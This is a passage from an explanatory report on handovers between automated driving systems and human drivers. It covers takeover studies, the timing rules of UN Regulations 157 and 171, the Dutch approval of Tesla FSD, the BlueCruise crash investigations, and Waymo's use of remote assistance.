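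The driving studies support parts of this argument better than others. There is good evidence that drivers lack a picture of the situation when they take over. In Gold's simulator, they braked and swerved much harder than manual drivers, even with slightly more time left to act. Fifteen minutes of automation was enough to produce this, so fading skill cannot explain it. The IIHS results support the claim about attention. The MIT results also fit that claim if early Autopilot failed often enough to keep its owners alert, but that is a guess until someone compares similar drivers using systems of different reliability.

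These studies offer little evidence that drivers lose their manual skill. None measured how well people drove before and after months of automation, and most owners still do much of their driving by hand. The drivers in ADAS-TO braked harder when the danger was greater, as competent drivers do, but without a comparison group this cannot rule out a gradual decline. Taking over is also a skill that improves with practice. People were a second faster at their second attempt, but a better system gives them less practice because they have to take over less often.

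Better automation can make driving safer even if Bainbridge is right on every point. Suppose a car needs help every 500 km and its driver misses 1 per cent of those occasions, or one every 50,000 km. A better car needs help every 5,000 km, but its driver has grown careless and misses 5 per cent, or one every 100,000 km. The better car is still twice as safe. If its driver misses 10 per cent, the two cars are equally safe, and above that the more reliable car is more dangerous.

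## How handovers are designed and regulated

United Nations Regulations No. 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping, and No. 171, for Level 2 assistance, set time limits for warning drivers and handing back control. Both apply in the European Union and many other countries, but not in the United States or China.

### A planned handover before an exit

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers cars that keep their lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to its treaty record (United Nations, 2020). Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

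A motorway exit is a planned event, because the system knows about it in advance. The takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The regulation sets no distance, but two of its other rules imply one. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop that should endanger people as little as possible. During this manoeuvre it should brake no harder than 4 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, the car therefore needs

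distance = 10v + v² / 8

The first term is the distance covered during the wait and the second is the braking distance. This gives 374 metres at 100 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. A car that brakes more gently has to warn its driver sooner. At a steady 100 km/h, the latest permissible sequence is:

| Time after the request | Distance to the exit | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 374 m | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its screens |
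| 4 s | 263 m | Makes the warning stronger, including a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s | 96 m | Switches on the hazard lights and begins to brake |
| 17 s | 0 m | Comes to a standstill |

Suppose the driver is watching a film. The film stops, the driver looks up, and after three seconds takes hold of the wheel. Before the car gives up control, it must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at a mirror. The driver then has about 290 metres left to steer towards the exit.

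The driver can also take over by turning the wheel firmly enough, or by pressing the off switch while holding the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but the automated steering stays on. Once the system has handed back control, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to Level 2 lane-centring, since that could leave the driver believing that the automation was still driving. The car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays available.

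Mercedes-Benz also gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, as Liang and colleagues note. The slowest drivers in simulator studies without time pressure took longer than that. A driver who needs 12 seconds finds the car slowing down and can still take over, whereas if the car were 10 seconds from an obstacle, it would already have crashed.

### When the lane markings vanish

Missing lane markings are an unplanned event, like roadworks or bad weather, so the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The 4-second and 10-second limits still apply. If the lines disappear under fresh asphalt, a car at a steady 100 km/h has to steer for at least 278 metres without them. It may slow down, but it must keep steering. If the driver doesn't respond, it must stop along a path that suits the traffic and the road. It may begin stopping at once only if it has a severe failure, such as the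 loss of its power supply.

A Level 3 system must therefore be able to drive for at least 10 seconds in the conditions that triggered its handover request. This demanding requirement helps explain why carmakers have restricted such systems to a few well-mapped roads.

Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so a system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the minimum-risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If its rear sensors detect no vehicle before it moves into another traffic lane, it must assume that one is just beyond their range, approaching at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. After the stop, the hazard lights stay on, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

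The driver can also become unavailable when the road is normal. The car issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. If a carmaker used these limits in full, a driver who passed out could travel for 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10), or about 1.5 km at 100 km/h, before the car began to stop.

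### What sensors reveal about attention

The cheapest way to monitor a driver is to measure torque, the twisting force on the steering column. The weight of a resting hand usually produces a little torque, but on a straight road a light, steady grip may produce almost none. A knee or a weight hung on the wheel can produce enough to be mistaken for a hand. In the IIHS study of people who drove a Tesla for a month, about half of the attention reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. A wheel that senses touch avoids many of these false alarms, but neither it nor a torque sensor can detect where the driver is looking.

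A camera facing the driver can estimate the direction of the eyes and head, so it detects someone reading a phone in their lap. A torque sensor misses this if the driver has one hand on the wheel. But a phone held up in front of the face is in almost the same direction as the road, and according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, American accident investigators found that current systems cannot distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

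A driver who is daydreaming with eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel passes every check. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle rules, acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

### Alerts for a driver who must keep watching

Regulation 171 requires cars to monitor both hands and eyes. If a driver looks away and does not look back, the latest permissible sequence above 10 km/h is:

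| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Makes the request stronger, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 s | Starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

A car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres before the first request and 500 metres before it begins to stop. When the driver's hands are off the wheel, the first request comes after 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. In the Mountain View crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, so even a car that met these rules might have issued its first request only one second before impact.

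A driver who looks back at the road for 200 milliseconds can be counted as attentive again, though most people need longer than that to understand a traffic situation. Carmakers must deal with drivers who repeatedly glance up and look away again, but they can choose how. If a driver lets the car begin more than one emergency stop, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

At the same exit or the same missing lane markings, a Level 2 system gives the driver a much weaker guarantee than a Level 3 system. When it detects that it is approaching one of its limits, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", but the regulation does not specify how many seconds. Once past the limit, it notifies the driver and ends its assistance in a way the driver can control. If a front tyre begins to cross a lane line, the system should keep helping as far as it can instead of suddenly releasing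 the wheel. The regulation also allows limits that the system cannot detect, provided that the carmaker convinces the approval authority that this is safe.

### Switching off or steering together

Suppose a driver steers 30 cm to the left to avoid a pothole. In some cars, this switches the automated steering off, and the driver has to switch it on again. With shared steering, the system yields while the driver turns the wheel and then resumes. UNECE's rules for Level 2 allow the system to remain active during such corrections and limit the force needed to override it to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

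NHTSA gave a good reason to prefer shared steering when it closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 111 of the 467 crashes it analysed in detail, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automated steering. The agency noted that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, whereas other carmakers' systems paused and resumed by themselves. It thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. It is unclear how many of the 111 crashes shared steering would have prevented, because some drivers may also have been distracted or going too fast.

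In a 2015 simulator experiment on shared steering, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter gave 32 drivers several kinds of guidance through the wheel. Some pushed towards the lane centre all the time, and others acted only when the car was more than half a metre off. All of them prevented errors of more than 0.7 metres. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, drivers briefly steered worse. The guidance that acted only on larger errors did not have this after-effect. Drivers can therefore come to rely on the system even while holding the wheel, which is a reason to fade out its support slowly.

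Shared steering also makes it harder to notice that the system has stopped. The driver needs a clear display to tell whether it has paused for a moment or ended its assistance because the lane lines have disappeared. If the system instead disengages abruptly when the driver turns the wheel, the driver knows, or should know, that it is off.

### Hands-free driving under the UN rules

The original Regulation 171 left blank spaces for rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. A first set of amendments filled them. It allowed system-initiated manoeuvres and let cars skip the request to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules. UN delegates adopted a second set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). Under this set, countries are to stop accepting certain type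 approvals, presumably those based on older versions, on 1 September 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026).

Another proposal would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, separated directions of traffic, and no junctions or crossings at road level. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would have to ask the driver, at least 7 seconds before such a road ends, to put their hands on the wheel. At the maximum speed of 130 km/h, the car covers 253 metres in that time. Takeover experiments also usually give 7 seconds of warning, but a hands-free Level 2 driver should need less time than the participants did, because this driver is already supposed to be watching the road. The UN working group sent the proposal to a vote in November 2026.

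Norway's delegate warned that this expansion to hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the group's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. This reply explains why the rules changed, but it includes no data on how drivers had behaved under the old ones.

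### The Dutch approval of FSD

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. According to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, RDW relied on Regulation 171 and Article 39 of the EU's approval law. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) explains that Article 39 provides exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules. Ford had already used this route for hands-free motorway driving. RDW stresses that FSD does not make the car self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them free to take over at once. If they are repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily locks them out of the system.

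RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million km driven with FSD in Europe. RDW compared test cars that used FSD with recent Teslas that did not have it. The comparison is useful, but people in test cars are probably more attentive than ordinary owners. In April, RDW called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, but in June it used the more cautious wording "at least as safe".

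According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km by June "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident, and its wording leaves open whether FSD was in use or only installed. If there were no incidents, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about one per 8 million km, with 95% confidence. That is encouraging for common kinds of crash, but 24 million km is far too little driving to assess deadly ones. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly.

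Several governments object to how FSD handles speed. In July, France refused to allow FSD because the car could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if the surrounding traffic did, but in September it allowed road tests. Sweden wants Tesla to remove the option to set a speed above the limit. The 2024 text of Regulation 171 bars such a setting as the default. Tesla reports 4.1 times fewer accidents with FSD than with manual driving, but Clubic points out that no independent body has audited the figure. Drivers may also choose FSD for easier trips, which could account for some of the difference.

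EU-wide approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026) counts 12 member states that already allow Tesla's driver assistance system, with 28.6 per cent of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4 per cent, just short of both thresholds. The committee meets on 15 December 2026 and may vote then. ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that a rejection would also cancel the national approvals. In Europe, Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators had concerns about the old name.

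### The newer UN rules, the United States and China

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It will be numbered 185. Regulation 157 prescribes specific times and braking rates, but the new regulation relies less on fixed tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes three main elements: the company's system for managing safety, a "safety case" (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitoring of vehicles on the road. This approach suits systems that must handle situations no test designer thought of, but it depends heavily on whether officials can find the weak points in a company's argument.

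The forum adopted a parallel text, called a global technical regulation, for countries that do not use the UN's approval system. China, the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan led the work on it, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries that voted for it must consider including it in their national law, but they need not adopt it unchanged.

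In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks for defects once the vehicles are on the road. No federal rule sets alert times like those in Regulation 171. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the country also does not require Level 2 systems to record data in a crash. A new system can therefore reach American drivers sooner than European ones, but regulators may learn about a weak alert only after crashes.

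China approves Level 3 models individually, as it did with the Arcfox, and is writing a national standard for Level 2 while monitoring the UN's. Its delegate told the UN group that the "highway-like road" category does not fit China's road classification, and such differences make it hard for countries to share rules that depend on road type.

### Whether the safeguards work

In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems. Its criteria included whether a system monitored both the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its alerts escalated, what it did if the driver never responded, and whether it allowed shared steering. IIHS rated no system good, one acceptable (from Lexus), two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings measure which protections a car has, not how many crashes they prevent.

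In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software with more prominent alerts and stricter conditions for using Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of whether this was enough. Some updated cars had crashed, though this does not prove that the update had no effect, since even a good safeguard will not prevent every crash. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. An optional safeguard like this is likely to protect careful drivers more than careless ones.

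The best-documented failures of a hands-free system involve Ford's BlueCruise. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* documents both cases. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation display. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, investigators found that this driver had received two alerts to watch the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. The alerts did not keep the driver's eyes on the road for long enough.

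In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and probably using a phone, and the car was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45. The NTSB also blamed Ford for allowing such a speed. Collision Repair Mag reports that drivers could set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the limit and turn off automatic emergency braking. The investigators found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively limit distraction. Ford replied that the investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

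Above 62 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control ignores stationary objects, because bridges and road signs could otherwise make the car brake suddenly for no reason. Jacobs writes in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that the car then relies on emergency braking, which may not respond in time at high speed or in the dark. At more than 70 mph, an attentive driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car, and the monitoring camera was supposed to make sure the driver was paying attention.

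Before the launch, Ford found in an early trial, which used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, that 80 per cent of participants missed critical warnings when the system disengaged. A quarter thought the car could steer without lane markings. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford then improved the dashboard graphics and alert wording. The company says it has seen no sign of such confusion among customers since the launch and that drivers have covered more than half a billion miles with the technology. That mileage does not refute the investigators' criticism, because most motorway miles involve no stopped car in the lane and so do not test whether the driver is watching.

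In March 2026 the NTSB called for federal performance standards for Level 2 systems, better monitoring of driver distraction, and mandatory recording of crash data. The recordings would probably be the most useful of these, since they would show how often alerts came, how drivers responded, and how often they responded too late.

### Removing the driver's duty

Waymo began as a project at Google, which let employees try a motorway driving system in 2013. Cameras in the cars recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep. Google dropped the idea of handing control back to a driver and worked on cars that would never need a driver to take over.

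A driverless car can still get stuck, for example where a police officer has blocked the road. Waymo's remote staff then look at the camera images and answer questions from the car or suggest a path. They do not steer the car remotely, and its software decides whether the suggestion is safe. This arrangement can work even with a poor connection. If the video arrives a quarter of a second late, a car at 50 km/h has already moved 3.5 metres. That delay would be a serious problem for steering but hardly affects a choice between two side streets. The car can also wait for an answer, whereas a driver who takes over at motorway speed has to act within seconds.

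Remote help can be overwhelmed when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as an all-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests caused delays and added to the congestion. One person may be able to help fifty cars with unrelated problems over a day, but if the same problem affects all fifty in the same minute, the company needs many more people or software that requests help less often.

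Tesla first ran its robotaxis with safety monitors on board and later removed them from some cars. In 2024 it advertised for engineers to build equipment that would let staff "access and control" its cars and robots remotely. Remote driving can free a stranded car when advice is not enough, but safety then depends partly on the connection. The car still needs its own minimum-risk manoeuvre in case the link fails, and a passenger in a Cybercab could not take over if it did.

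### Is Level 3 a useful middle step?

Supporters of Level 3 can point out that drivers no longer have to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong. Reading while the system is driving is an intended use. Carmakers can also avoid automating the hardest situations, because a human still drives in towns and at junctions.

The case against Level 3 starts with the 10 seconds the driver has to respond, during which the car must handle sudden braking ahead, vehicles cutting in and its own faults without help. This requires much of the equipment and proof that a Level 4 motorway system would need. Customers pay for that but still aren't allowed to sleep or move to another seat, and so far they have been able to use the systems on very few roads. Land Line noted in spring 2026 that, in the United States, Mercedes-Benz could offer Drive Pilot only on certain roads in California and Nevada.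 When the takeover request comes, the driver may also have been disengaged from driving for much longer than a Level 2 driver ever should be.

BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew their Level 3 systems mainly because of cost and limited use, so the withdrawals are not evidence that Level 3 handovers were unsafe. The systems also covered too little distance to show whether the handovers were safe.

ArcaMax reports that Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* reports that the next version of Ford's BlueCruise, for an electric pickup priced at about $30,000, will be Level 2 and will drive from motorway entrance to exit, including merges and splits.
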